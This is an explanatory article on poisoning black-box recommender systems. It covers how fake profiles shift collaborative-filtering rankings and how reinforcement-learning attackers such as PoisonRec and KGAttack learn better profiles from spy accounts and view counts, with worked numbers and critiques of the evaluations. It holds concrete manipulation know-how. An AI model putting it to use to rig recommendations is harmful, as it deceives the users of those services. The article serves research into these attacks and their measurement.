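# Poisoning black-box recommender systems with attackers that learn from the system's responses

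## How recommenders learn from users and what fake users can change

A recommender system is software that ranks items for each user based on records of users' past interactions. Online shops use recommenders to choose which products to display, and video and music services use them to choose what to offer next. On many services anyone can open an account, so a person who controls enough accounts can create some of these records. Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by adding crafted records to its training data. In a recommender system, the crafted records are usually fake profiles, which are sequences of clicks, ratings or purchases made through accounts the attacker controls. The attacker usually wants the system to show one chosen item, called the target item, to more people.

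Researchers have studied such attacks since the early 2000s. Newer work concerns attackers who cannot see inside the system. They inject fake profiles, watch how the system responds, and use reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to choose better profiles for the next round. Whether the effect lasts or grows depends a good deal on how the system turns interactions into rankings.

### From interactions to a ranked list

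Most of these attacks target collaborative filtering, which relies only on past user behaviour and needs no description of the items (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009, *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*). A collaborative filter finds people with similar histories, or items that the same people tend to like, and uses these similarities to make recommendations.

Recommenders learn from explicit feedback, which is a stated opinion such as a star rating, and from implicit feedback, which is a trace of behaviour such as a purchase or a viewing. Hu, Koren and Volinsky point out in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that implicit records hold little evidence of what people dislike. On a rating site, an attacker can use a fake profile to give a rival item one star. But a fake profile made of clicks can only add positive events, so the attacker has to lower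 an item's rank by promoting others.

Matrix factorisation, a standard form of collaborative filtering, gives each user *u* a short list of numbers $p_u$ and each item *i* a list $q_i$ of the same length. The predicted rating is their product:

$$\hat r_{ui} = q_i^{T} p_u$$

The system finds these numbers by minimising the sum of the squared errors $(r_{ui} - q_i^{T} p_u)^2$ over all known ratings, plus a penalty, weighted by a constant λ, that keeps the numbers small. Every user's score for an item uses the same $q_i$, so fake users can change real users' scores by rating the item. Their ratings add terms to the sum, and the system adjusts $q_i$ to fit them.

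In a toy case, each user has one number, which stands for a taste for science fiction, and nobody has rated the item. Fake users get the number 1 by also clicking what science-fiction fans click, and each records a 1 for the item. If their numbers stay fixed, the best value of *q* for *n* fake users is n/(n + λ). With λ = 1, one fake user gives 0.5, three give 0.75 and nine give 0.9, so each extra fake user adds less than the one before. For a real fan whose number is 0.8, the item's score rises from 0 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.72 respectively, while for a user whose number is 0 it does not change. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attacks the version for implicit feedback, in which the sum also covers missing interactions at a different weight, so all the real users who never clicked the item lower its score.

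The system then sorts items by score and shows the top K. A higher score helps the attacker only if it moves the item into the top K. Lam and Riedl (2004) found in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* that the median search through recommendations on the film site MovieLens ended within the first 40 items.

None of this happens until the system updates its parameters. According to *When to Retrain* (2026), industrial retraining pipelines take hours to days, and operators prefer periodic schedules because they are predictable. The largest services update faster. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes production systems that train continuously on streamed interactions and copy the results to the serving machines minutes later. In a ByteDance system, more than a tenth of the stored user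 and item vectors changed within ten minutes. Accuracy fell quickly without updates and recovered sharply after each one.

An attacker therefore waits minutes to days to see what an injection did. The type of update should also affect how long the injection's effect lasts. A system that retrains on its full log uses the fake profiles each time, whereas an incremental learner trains on them once, and later data may weaken their effect.

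### Twelve fake users

The simplest collaborative filter needs no vectors and only counts co-visitations, which are cases where the same user visits both of two items. Suppose that, of the users who clicked item A, 12 also clicked B, 9 clicked C and 1 clicked the target item. The list beside A ("people who viewed this also viewed") shows B, then C, then the target. If 12 fake users each click A and the target, the target's count rises to 13. After the next update, everyone who opens A's page sees the target first, even though real users have not changed their behavior.

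Real services correct for popularity, since an item that everybody visits shares visitors with every other item. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), Yang, Gong and Cai give the general rule that a pair's score is its number of co-visitations divided by some function of the two items' total visits. Based on the companies' own publications, they took this function to be the product of the totals at YouTube and the square root of the product at Amazon. For the example, suppose that B has 100 total visits, C has 60 and the target has 20. These totals are invented, and A's can be left out because it is the same in every comparison.

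| Scoring rule | B | C | Target before | Fake users needed for first place | Target after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 12 | 9 | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Count ÷ square root of visits | 1.20 | 1.16 | 0.22 | 6 | 1.37 |
| Count ÷ visits | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.17 |

The same attack takes four times as much fake activity under one rule as under another, and an attacker who does not know the rule cannot tell how much is needed. A system may also leave out items with too few visits, as YouTube's did according to Yang and colleagues. If the cut-off were 30, the target in the example would need ten fake visitors before it could appear in any list, whatever its score.

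### Goals, access and measurement

The example is a promotion attack. A demotion attack tries to make the system recommend the target item less often. Under the raw count, four fake users who click A and C would demote B, because C would then lead B by 13 to 12.

Both are poisoning, because they act through the data the system learns from. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) distinguishes poisoning from profile pollution, which changes the input at the time of use. The attacker plants false entries in a particular person's browsing history, and the unaltered model then recommends the wrong thing to that person. Poisoning alters the model, so it also affects people whose accounts the attacker never touched.

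*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and its parameters. A grey-box attacker knows part of this, typically the interaction data but not the algorithm. A black-box attacker sees only the system's outputs, such as recommendation lists or view counts. Researchers use these labels inconsistently. Xie and colleagues describe a "black-box victim model", but their attacker has all the real users' data, so the setting is grey-box, as they also call it. The difference matters when comparing results, because having other users' data is a large advantage.

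The usual measure of success is the hit ratio, HR@K, the share of evaluated users whose top K recommendations include the target item. If 20 of 1,000 users have the target in their top ten, HR@10 is 0.02. Some experiments promote several targets at once and count a hit when any of them appears, which gives a higher ratio than a single target would. The starting ratio is often tiny, so a large percentage rise can mean very few extra users.

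### The attack as a problem in two levels

The attacker chooses data, and the system then trains on that data. The choice has to anticipate the training, and most recent work writes this as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{D_f} L_{atk}(\theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{rec}(D_r \cup D_f;\, \theta)$$

Here $D_r$ is the real users' data, $D_f$ the fake profiles and θ the model's parameters. The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary retraining, which finds the parameters that best fit the real and fake records together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses fake profiles to minimize the loss $L_{atk}$, which is low when the retrained model ranks the target item highly for real users. A budget limits the number of fake profiles and the number of interactions in each.

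An attacker cannot feasibly try every possible set of fake data. With the limits that Xie and colleagues set on a MovieLens data set (3,232 items, about 60 fake users, 38 interactions each), the size of the search space, by their formula, is a number with roughly 8,000 digits. An attacker with enough knowledge follows a gradient instead. By the chain rule, this gradient has two factors: how the trained parameters change with the fake data, and how the attack loss changes with the parameters. Zhao and colleagues note that the second factor is easy to compute. Most white-box methods approximate the first, which is hard to compute because the parameters are themselves the result of a minimisation.

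A grey-box attacker can do the same calculation on a surrogate, a substitute recommender that it trains for the purpose. A black-box attacker with no surrogate has no gradient to follow, but it can inject fake data, wait for the system to retrain and look at the result. PoisonRec, an early reinforcement learning attack, addresses this situation.

### Fixed recipes, and why they fail on some systems

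The first attacks filled in fake profiles by a rule chosen in advance, without solving an optimisation problem. Lam and Riedl tested two such rules on about a million MovieLens ratings. Their RandomBot gave the target item the highest rating (or the lowest, for demotion) and rated all other films at random around 3.6, the average of the whole data set. Their AverageBot did the same but centred each rating on that film's own average, which many sites publish. Later researchers added the bandwagon attack, in which the fake profile also includes very popular items and so overlaps with the histories of many real users. According to *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024), these rules all make fake users resemble real ones and make the target item occur together with well-chosen others.

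How well this worked in 2004 depended on the algorithm. With 100 AverageBots promoting a set of 22 films, the films' presence in users' top 40 rose by 1,918 percent on a system that compares users with users. On a system that compares items with items, it rose by only 117 percent, less than the 158 percent achieved with 25 bots. Demotion with RandomBots backfired on the item-based system, where 100 bots that gave the films the lowest possible rating raised their presence by 333 percent. Lam and Riedl were unsure why this happened, but an attacker who followed a fixed strategy and couldn't see the results would have continued the attack.

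The large figures also depend on a large number of fake ratings. Each bot rated all 3,404 films, so 100 bots added some 340,000 ratings to a data set of one million. Xie and colleagues limited fake users to 1 percent of the number of real users, each with a history of average length. Under that limit, the recipes had almost no effect on MovieLens. Against a matrix factorisation model, HR@20 (counting any of five targets) rose from 0.0614 to 0.0620 with random profiles and to 0.0630 with a recipe that mixes in popular items. Both changes are well within the variation between runs. On data from Gowalla, a location-sharing service, the popular-item recipe raised the hit ratio of one graph-based model by a third, from 0.0099 to 0.0132, but that of the matrix factorisation model again barely changed.

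O'Mahony et al. (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the domain. That is compatible with the failures above, since knowing a film's average rating is different from knowing which algorithm will process the fake ratings. Optimising an attack does not remove its dependence on the algorithm either. One gradient attack that Xie and colleagues tested raised HR@10 by 32 percent on the model it was optimised against and by 16 to 22 percent on three others. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, stress that fixed recipes are also weak because a defender who has worked out the pattern can look for it.

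### Three meanings of "growing"

An attacker who watches the results and adjusts might do better on all these counts, and papers on such attackers often report that effectiveness grows over time. The two-level formulation is not enough to define this growth, because it includes only one retraining and a fixed set of real records. A live system retrains repeatedly, and real users keep acting on what they see, so "growing" can mean at least three things.

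Learning gain is improvement that comes from the attacker choosing better fake interactions after each round. A rising curve is weak evidence of it, because accumulated fake profiles can also raise the curve. In the co-visitation example, an attacker who repeats the same twelve clicks every round raises the target's count from 13 to 25 to 37 without learning anything. To isolate learning, an experimenter has to test the attacker's early and late choices with the same budget on identical copies of the system.

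The residual effect is the promotion that remains after the attacker stops injecting. Suppose the attacker stops when the target has 13 co-visitations and B has 12, and B then gains one real co-visitation a day while the target gains none. B ties the target after one day and leads after two. To measure the residual effect, an experiment has to continue after the last injection and compare the attacked system with an unattacked copy, because an item's popularity changes even without an attack.

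Amplification is extra promotion that arises when real users respond to the promoted item and the system learns from their responses. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (Roy, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes the underlying loop for biased systems in general, in which people interact with the lists they get and those interactions re-enter the data. If first place brings the target three real co-visitations a day, it has 43 after ten days against B's 22, even if the attacker does nothing more. If the service then finds and deletes all twelve fake users, the target still leads B with 31, because real users' clicks now sustain the promotion.

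To show that users' responses amplify an attack, a study has to include real users, or a believable model of them, and a comparison in which the system does not learn from those responses. Lam and Riedl suspected this effect in 2004. They cited an experiment in which people shifted their own ratings towards manipulated predictions, and warned that misled users could then mislead others. Users' responses can also weaken an attack, because real users who see an unsuitable item may ignore it or rate it badly, and the system learns from that as well.

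## The attack written as a reinforcement learning problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts on an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase it. In research on recommendation, the agent is usually the recommender. In *Large-scale Interactive Recommendation with Tree-structured Policy Gradient*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2018) trained a recommender whose actions are the items it shows and whose rewards come from users' ratings.

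*PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) reverses the roles by making the attacker the agent and the recommender and its real users the environment. In *Adversarial Attacks for Black-box Recommender Systems via Copying Transferable Cross-domain User Profiles* (2021), Fan, Zhao and colleagues describe PoisonRec as the first reinforcement learning method for generating fake profiles against a black-box recommender.

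### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. *Aligning GPTRec with Beyond-Accuracy Goals with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how, at each step, the agent observes the state $s_t$ and draws an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, which assigns a probability to each action. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

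PoisonRec treats a fake profile as a path through a Markov decision process. The state is the profile so far, an action is the next item to click, and the reward is the exposure that the target items get after the injection. Suppose a fake account has clicked A and D. The policy might give the target item a probability of 0.10 and item B 0.05, and spread the rest over the catalogue. If the attacker draws B, the state becomes (A, D, B). Because the attacker controls the account, the drawn item fully determines the next state. The recommender's response affects only the reward, after the profile is complete.

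Fan and colleagues describe PoisonRec's feedback signal as the observable number of page views on the target items. The survey *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (2024) lists a similar measure, RecNum, which counts the page views that contain target items. If a list shows the target to a thousand people who ignore it, RecNum rises by a thousand, but the target's own page gets no extra views. Views of the target's own page also depend on how real users respond, so an attacker who maximises them is partly selecting for attacks that real users amplify.

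*Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes the same kind of problem in detail for a later attack, KGAttack. Fan and colleagues also treat CopyAttack+ as a reinforcement learning problem, but this attack copies real users' profiles from another service that has many of the same items, rather than building profiles click by click. In both attacks, the reward comes from spy accounts, which the attacker uses to read recommendation lists. An episode is one complete run of the process.

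| | KGAttack | CopyAttack+ |
|---|---|---|
| State | Items in the current fake profile | Target item and all profiles injected so far |
| Action | Next item | Which real profile to copy, and how much of it to keep |
| Reward | Share of spy accounts with the target in their top K, after the last item | The same share, after an injection |
| Episode ends | When the profile reaches a fixed length | When the promotion succeeds or the budget runs out |

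KGAttack treats each profile as a separate episode, and its state holds no record of earlier rounds. An episode of CopyAttack+ covers several injections, so a profile that achieves little alone can still earn credit for helping a later one. Neither reward includes exposure after the attacker stops, and the discount factor doesn't account for it either, because it only weights steps within an episode. A policy trained on these rewards may well produce a residual effect, but training doesn't select for one. To select for it, the attacker would have to extend each episode over later updates without new injections and add up the exposure there, which would make every trial much slower.

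### One round

A round of an attack like PoisonRec or KGAttack goes as follows.

1. The attacker runs the policy once for each of N fake accounts. KGAttack starts each profile with the target item. The policy network gives the available items probabilities, the attacker draws one, adds it to the profile, and repeats until the profile has T items.
2. The attacker injects the N profiles.
3. The recommender updates on data that now include them.
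4. The attacker reads the feedback signal and turns it into a reward.
5. The attacker changes the policy so that choices followed by high rewards become more likely, and starts again with the new policy.

In KGAttack, a recurrent neural network reads the profile one item at a time and condenses it into a short list of numbers, which the policy network takes as input. The policy network can therefore respond appropriately to new profiles, as long as they resemble ones it was trained on.

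Researchers can run the third step on demand in a simulation, but an attacker on a live service has to wait for the service to update. 1,000 rounds take almost three years if the service updates once a day, or about a week if it updates every ten minutes. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) lists the cost of training and restricted access to real systems among the practical complications, and trains its attacker on a simulated recommender.

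Some of KGAttack's tests don't retrain the recommender after injecting fake profiles. One target was PinSage, which represents each item using the users and items linked to it. New profiles change those links, so they can change the recommendations immediately. Chen, Fan and colleagues kept PinSage's parameters frozen and called this an evasion attack. It isn't poisoning in the sense used here, because the model never trains on the fake data. They also attacked two other recommenders that did retrain after the injection.

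### Learning without the recommender's gradient

An attacker who solves the two-level problem with gradients has to know how the trained recommender changes with the fake data. A policy gradient needs no such knowledge. Let τ be a complete profile, R(τ) its reward, and φ the parameters of the attacker's policy network (θ remains the recommender's). The attacker wants to maximise the average reward:

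$$J(\phi) = \sum_{\tau} P_\phi(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau)\, \nabla_\phi \log P_\phi(\tau) \right]$$

The probability of a profile is the product of the policy's probabilities for each click and the environment's probabilities for each next state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms don't contain φ, so their derivatives are zero, and only the policy's terms remain, which the attacker can compute from its own network. The attacker needs only one number from the recommender, R(τ), which it observes, so *PoisonRec* can work in what Song and colleagues call the strict black-box setting.

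The reward alone is a noisy guide. If every injection earns something, then every choice gets pushed up, including the poor ones. Practical methods therefore replace the reward with an advantage, $\hat A_t$, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimate of the gradient as

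$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[ \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat A_t \right]$$

where the average runs over a batch of recorded actions.

Suppose four injections earn rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 10. If the attacker uses their average, 4, as the expected reward, the advantages are −4, −2, 0 and 6. The update makes the clicks in the first two injections less likely and the clicks in the fourth more likely, while the third adds nothing to the update.

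The size of each push depends on how likely the click already was. Most policy networks give every item a score and convert the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax. If a click in the best injection had a probability of 0.10, its contribution to the gradient raises that item's score by an amount proportional to 6 × (1 − 0.10) = 5.4. It also lowers the scores of the other items the policy could have chosen, with a downward push of 6 × 0.20 = 1.2 for an item with a probability of 0.20. If the click had already had a probability of 0.99, the upward push would be only 6 × 0.01 = 0.06.

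### Limiting each update

Each batch of injections takes substantial resources, so an attacker would like to take many gradient steps on it. But the gradient estimate is accurate only near the policy that generated the data. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated steps on the same batch often lead to "destructively large policy updates". Their method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), removes the incentive to change the policy a lot in one update. KGAttack trains its policy with PPO because rewards are sparse and each interaction with the target takes substantial resources.

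PPO compares the new and old probabilities of each recorded action:

$$r_t(\phi) = \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\phi_{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

It then maximises

$$L^{CLIP}(\phi) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[ \min\left( r_t(\phi)\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t(\phi),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t \right) \right]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer endpoint. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

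The click in the best injection has an advantage of 6. If its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the ratio is 1.5, so the unclipped term is 1.5 × 6 = 9 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 6 = 7.2. PPO uses the smaller value, 7.2, which is also the value at a probability of 0.12. Raising the probability beyond 0.12 therefore doesn't increase this click's term in the objective. The click no longer pushes the probability up past that point, but clipping doesn't prevent it from reaching 0.15 or pull it back down.

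Because PPO takes the smaller of the two terms, clipping does not limit the correction of a mistake. For example, suppose a click in the worst injection has an advantage of −4, but its probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.15, perhaps as a side effect of other updates. The unclipped term is −6 and the clipped term is −4.8, so PPO takes −6 and the full correction applies. If the probability has instead fallen to 0.07, the ratio is 0.7, the terms are −2.8 and −3.2, and PPO takes −3.2. That value stays the same if the probability falls further, so PPO stops pushing it down.

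Schulman and colleagues compared the variants on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 for ε = 0.1 and 0.70 for ε = 0.3. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than random, because of a very bad result on one task. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a way to approximate, with little computation, a trust region, which limits how far one update may move the policy.

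It isn't clear how well this evidence carries over to attacks, because each of those runs had a million time steps and a physics simulator that behaved the same way throughout. The limit also applies to each click separately, so if every click in a 20-item profile becomes 1.2 times as likely, the whole profile becomes 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times as likely. After one lucky round, the policy could concentrate on a few near-copies of the profile that happened to do well.

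### What Q-learning would do instead

Q-learning estimates the value of actions and derives its choices from those estimates. It learns a function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well from then on. After each step it moves its estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where *s′* is the next state. It then usually picks the action with the highest Q.

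In the attack, a reward of 10 first changes Q-learning's estimate for the last click. The next pass uses that new estimate to update the estimate for the previous click, and so on back to the start of the profile, so a simple version of Q-learning needs about 20 passes over a 20-click profile. These passes use stored data and need no new injections. Q-learning can also reuse records from much older policies, which helps when each round takes hours, whereas PPO needs data from a policy close to the current one.

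Old records are useful only if the recommender still responds as it did when the attacker collected them. Greedy selection also makes the same choice whenever the state is the same. All fake accounts start from the same state, so they would all produce the same profile without added randomness. A policy that samples its actions from probabilities already produces varied profiles. Attacks use both approaches, and the one in *DRLAttack* (2025) uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q.

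Another objection to Q-learning, from Chen, Dai and colleagues, is that finding the maximum requires scoring every item. On a Netflix data set with 17,770 items, their Q-learning baseline took 34.6 seconds to make a million decisions, and their own method took 3.9. An ordinary policy network also has to score every item before it can assign probabilities. The difference in speed is large for a recommender with millions of users, but an attacker who needs 2,000 clicks a round would save less than a tenth of a second, which is negligible compared with the hours of waiting for the recommender to update.

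### Replacing one large choice with many small ones

A large catalogue mainly makes exploration harder for the attacker. With 17,632 items and profiles of 20 clicks, there are about 10⁸⁵ possible profiles. If 100 accounts make 20 clicks each, a round tests 2,000 clicks, and an untrained policy that chooses items uniformly at random clicks each item 0.11 times on average. After five rounds, it would still have missed more than half of the catalogue.

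Song and colleagues responded with what they call a Biased Complete Binary Tree, which reformulates the set of actions to improve the attack. In a complete binary tree, every branching point leads to two others until the path reaches a leaf, and all leaves lie at nearly the same depth. If each leaf holds one item, choosing an item means walking down from the root. Fourteen two-way choices distinguish 16,384 items, slightly too few, so some of the 17,632 items need a fifteenth. About 15 small choices replace one choice among 17,632. The probability of an item is the product of the probabilities along its path:

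$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{k=1}^{d} \pi_k(c_k \mid s)$$

where $c_k$ is the branch taken at level *k* and *d* is the depth.

Items in the same part of the tree share most of their path, so a reward for one item also affects its neighbours. Suppose an item lies 15 choices deep, every branch starts with a probability of 0.5, and an update raises each branch leading to the item to 0.6. The item becomes 1.2¹⁵, or about 15, times as likely to be chosen. The item beside it shares the first 14 choices and becomes about 10 times as likely, even if no fake account has clicked it. Every item on the other side of the root becomes 0.8 times as likely. This sharing helps if neighbouring items have similar effects on the recommender, but it mostly spreads errors if the attacker has arranged the items at random.

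Branches near the leaves also get little data. If the 2,000 clicks in a round are spread evenly, the root gets 2,000 trials, each of the 1,024 branching points ten levels down gets about two, and each one at the bottom averages less than one. The policy can quickly learn which half of the catalogue works better, but it takes far longer to learn which of two neighbouring items is better.

In an unbiased tree with even odds, the policy would click the target about once in 16,000 clicks, so most early rounds would contain no click on it. In Chen, Fan and colleagues' tests against PinSage on MovieLens, profiles of random items left the target's HR@20 at 0.000, while profiles with the target and otherwise random items raised it to 0.464. If rewards stay at zero, the policy has nothing to learn from. Biasing the tree can address this, for example by putting the target items on their own branch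 at the root, so that an untrained policy clicks them half the time.

Chen, Dai and colleagues introduced their tree-structured policy for recommenders two years before PoisonRec. They choose a depth *d* and give each branching point *c* branches, where *c* is the *d*-th root of the number of items, rounded up. Each branching point has its own small policy network. For the 17,770 items in the Netflix dataset and a depth of 2, *c* is 134, so the policy makes two choices among 134 branches instead of one among all the items. Each decision requires computing at most 268 probabilities, compared with about 30 in a binary tree.

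They tried tree depths from 1 to 4, where 1 means no tree. Depth 2 earned the highest reward, but the other depths were only slightly worse. A binary tree of 15 levels is far outside that range. Such a deep tree may suit an attacker better than a recommender, because sharing between items helps more when trials are scarce, but their experiment can't show whether it does.

The arrangement of the items also mattered. Chen, Dai and colleagues compared six ways of grouping similar items in the same branch. The best used every user's rating of each item, which a black-box attacker lacks. CopyAttack+ uses a similar tree to choose which profiles to copy, but avoids this problem because the profiles come from a service whose data the attacker has. It skips every profile that doesn't contain the target item.

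KGAttack narrows the choice with public information. It uses a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which director made which film. The policy first picks an anchor from the items already in the profile. It then picks the next item from a limited pool of items close to the anchor in the graph. For some steps, the attacker makes the target itself the anchor. Chen, Fan and colleagues removed parts of this design and measured HR@20 against PinSage:

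| | MovieLens | Book-Crossing | Last.FM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full KGAttack | 0.672 | 0.934 | 0.460 |
| Without the limited pool | 0.628 | 0.930 | 0.438 |
| Without the anchor step | 0.532 | 0.926 | 0.430 |

The structure of the choice made a clear difference on MovieLens but almost none on the book data set, perhaps because even the weakest version reached more than nine in ten users there. PinSage was not retrained in these tests, so they measure how well the policy searches but not how much the structure would help with retraining.

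### One reward for many clicks

KGAttack's reward is zero for every click except the last. All N profiles in a round share the same reward, since the attacker injects them together and can't separate their effects. With 50 profiles of 20 clicks, the policy gets only one number as feedback on 1,000 choices. If three of the profiles produced the whole effect, the other 47 still get the same reward.

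For this reason, all clicks in an injection had the same advantage in the worked update above. To tell them apart, KGAttack trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from a partial profile. Suppose the critic predicts 4 after two clicks and 9 after the third. The third click then gets credit for the gain of 5, whatever came later. Schulman and colleagues describe estimators that combine such differences across steps. But the critic learns from the same few rewards as the policy, so its predictions early in an attack are little better than guesses. Averaging over many rounds would separate useful clicks from useless ones, but the attacker would have to wait longer.

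With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives with the twentieth click counts at only 0.135 of its value when calculating the return for the first. Discounting makes sense when rewards are really delayed, but here all 20 clicks reach the recommender in the same batch, and matrix factorisation ignores their order. A discount below 1 therefore makes early clicks look less valuable than late ones when nothing in the environment justifies the difference. Recommenders that predict the next item from a sequence do use the order, but the discount still models delay rather than the effect of order.

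The reward is also coarse and noisy. With 50 spy accounts, the hit ratio moves in steps of 0.02. If the true value is 0.10, the measured value has a standard error of about 0.04, so the attacker can easily mistake a worse policy for a better one. When the target is far below the top K on every account, small improvements in its rank don't change the reward. All injections earn 0, so all advantages are 0 and the policy doesn't change.

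### A recommender that is hidden and keeps changing

The Markov condition requires the state to contain everything that affects the reward. A partial fake profile doesn't meet this condition, because the reward also depends on the recommender's parameters, real users' records and earlier injections. This hidden information makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The state in CopyAttack+ includes the attacker's past injections, but not what real users have done since.

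The formulation still holds when some information is hidden, as long as that information stays fixed. If an experimenter restores the recommender to the same starting point before every injection, the hidden parameters are a constant part of the environment, and the average reward for a finished profile never changes. The process is then a Markov decision process, and the policy gradient points in the right direction on average.

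An attacker might gain a lot from seeing the learner's internal state. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses an attacker who alters the rewards that a learning agent receives. When the limits on the attack are loose, an attacker who adapts to the agent's internal state can force a chosen behaviour in polynomial time (a fixed power of the problem's size), while one who doesn't adapt needs exponential time. PoisonRec adapts only to the system's outputs, which is a weaker form of adaptation. Because the theorem concerns a different kind of learner and a better-informed attacker, it is weak evidence of how fast PoisonRec should learn.

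A live service does not return to its starting state between injections. Fake profiles from earlier rounds stay in the data, real users keep clicking, and the operator may change the algorithm. Suppose the attacker makes the four injections from the worked example one after another on the same system, and all four are equally good. The rewards may still be 0, 2, 4 and 10 because the fake profiles accumulate. The update then gives the fourth injection an advantage of 6 and the first an advantage of −4, so the policy shifts towards whatever the fourth contained.

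Rewarding only the change since the previous round would give 0, 2, 2 and 6, which still favours the last injection, because a target that already ranks high needs less help to enter the lists. A critic given the round number could learn to predict the rise, but it would need data from several complete attacks, and a live attacker has only one. The policy may still improve if good injections earn clearly more reward than the trend predicts.

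## Experiments in which the attacker learns from the target's own responses

PoisonRec, CopyAttack, KGAttack and DRLAttack learn from the responses of the recommender they attack. Researchers have tested them on their own recommenders, trained on public data sets, where they could inject profiles and read the results at will. The learning attackers usually beat attacks that follow fixed rules, often by a wide margin. It is less clear how much of the margin comes from learning, partly because the experiments differ in what the attacker observes and how researchers measure success.

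### What view counts and spy accounts reveal

PoisonRec takes its reward from page views, which cover all visitors and require no accounts beyond the fake ones. But page views also include visits that don't come from recommendations, such as those from search engines. If an item averages 1,000 views a day and visitors arrive independently, chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 32, so an attacker can't detect an effect of 20 views in one day. On a real site, changes in prices, seasons and news add more noise. The same 20 views would stand out for an obscure item that averages four views a day, because its count usually varies by only about two. A view count also doesn't show how close the target item is to entering people's recommendation lists.

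Spy accounts let the attacker see the recommendation lists themselves, including the target item's exact rank if it appears. But the attacker has to create the accounts, give them histories and read their lists after each injection. In the CopyAttack+ experiments, Fan and colleagues queried 50 spy accounts after every three injected profiles, so a full attack with 30 profiles required reading 500 lists.

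A spy account's recommendations also depend on its own history, so if that history is untypical, the attacker's reward can rise while real users' recommendations stay the same. The KGAttack experiments largely avoid this problem because Chen and colleagues used 50 real users from the data set as spy accounts and measured success on 500 others from the same source. A real attacker would have to invent the histories and guess what a typical one looks like.

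### Building profiles item by item

Song and colleagues tested PoisonRec on eight widely used recommendation algorithms and four real-world data sets, and reported good attack performance on various systems. The breadth of the test is important because the fixed recipes of 2004 worked well on one algorithm and sometimes backfired on another. "Good" doesn't say how large the effect was, but a later experiment gives figures for a stated budget. Chen and colleagues reran PoisonRec as a baseline for KGAttack, with 75 fake profiles of 16 items each (four on the music data set Last.FM). They promoted ten items that had fewer than ten interactions each. These are the HR@20 results against PinSage, whose parameters stayed frozen:

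| | MovieLens | Book-Crossing | Last.FM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.000 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Target plus random items | 0.464 | 0.706 | 0.242 |
| Target plus random related items | 0.398 | 0.862 | 0.282 |
| PoisonRec | 0.610 | 0.930 | 0.442 |
| KGAttack | 0.672 | 0.934 | 0.452 |

These ratios look very large because of how the experiment counts a hit. For each user, Chen and colleagues drew 100 random items the user had not interacted with and checked whether the target ranked in the top 20 among them. An item ranked at random would score a hit about 20 percent of the time, which is close to the starting ratios for Book-Crossing and Last.FM. Book-Crossing has 306,776 items, so ranking in the top 20 of 100 corresponds to ranking in roughly the top 61,000 of the whole catalogue. A ratio of 0.93 therefore doesn't mean that 93 percent of users would see the book.

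The attacker's reward came from the same short lists, so the attacker could earn a reward long before the target item came near a real top 20. A live attacker would get no reward at that stage. Chen and colleagues took this procedure from CopyAttack, so the hit ratios in the CopyAttack experiments are probably too high as well.

KGAttack beat PoisonRec clearly on MovieLens and by 0.004 and 0.010 on the other two data sets. Its advantage should come from the knowledge graph, which on MovieLens links films to 182,011 entities such as directors, actors and genres. For example, the graph connects the fifth *Pirates of the Caribbean* film to the first, whose fans are a natural audience for the fifth. The attacker first gives every entity a list of numbers, chosen so that, for instance, the numbers for "Avatar" plus those for "directed by" come close to those for "James Cameron". A graph neural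 network then mixes each item's numbers with those of its neighbours. On MovieLens, HR@20 fell from 0.672 to 0.598 without the first step and to 0.630 without the second.

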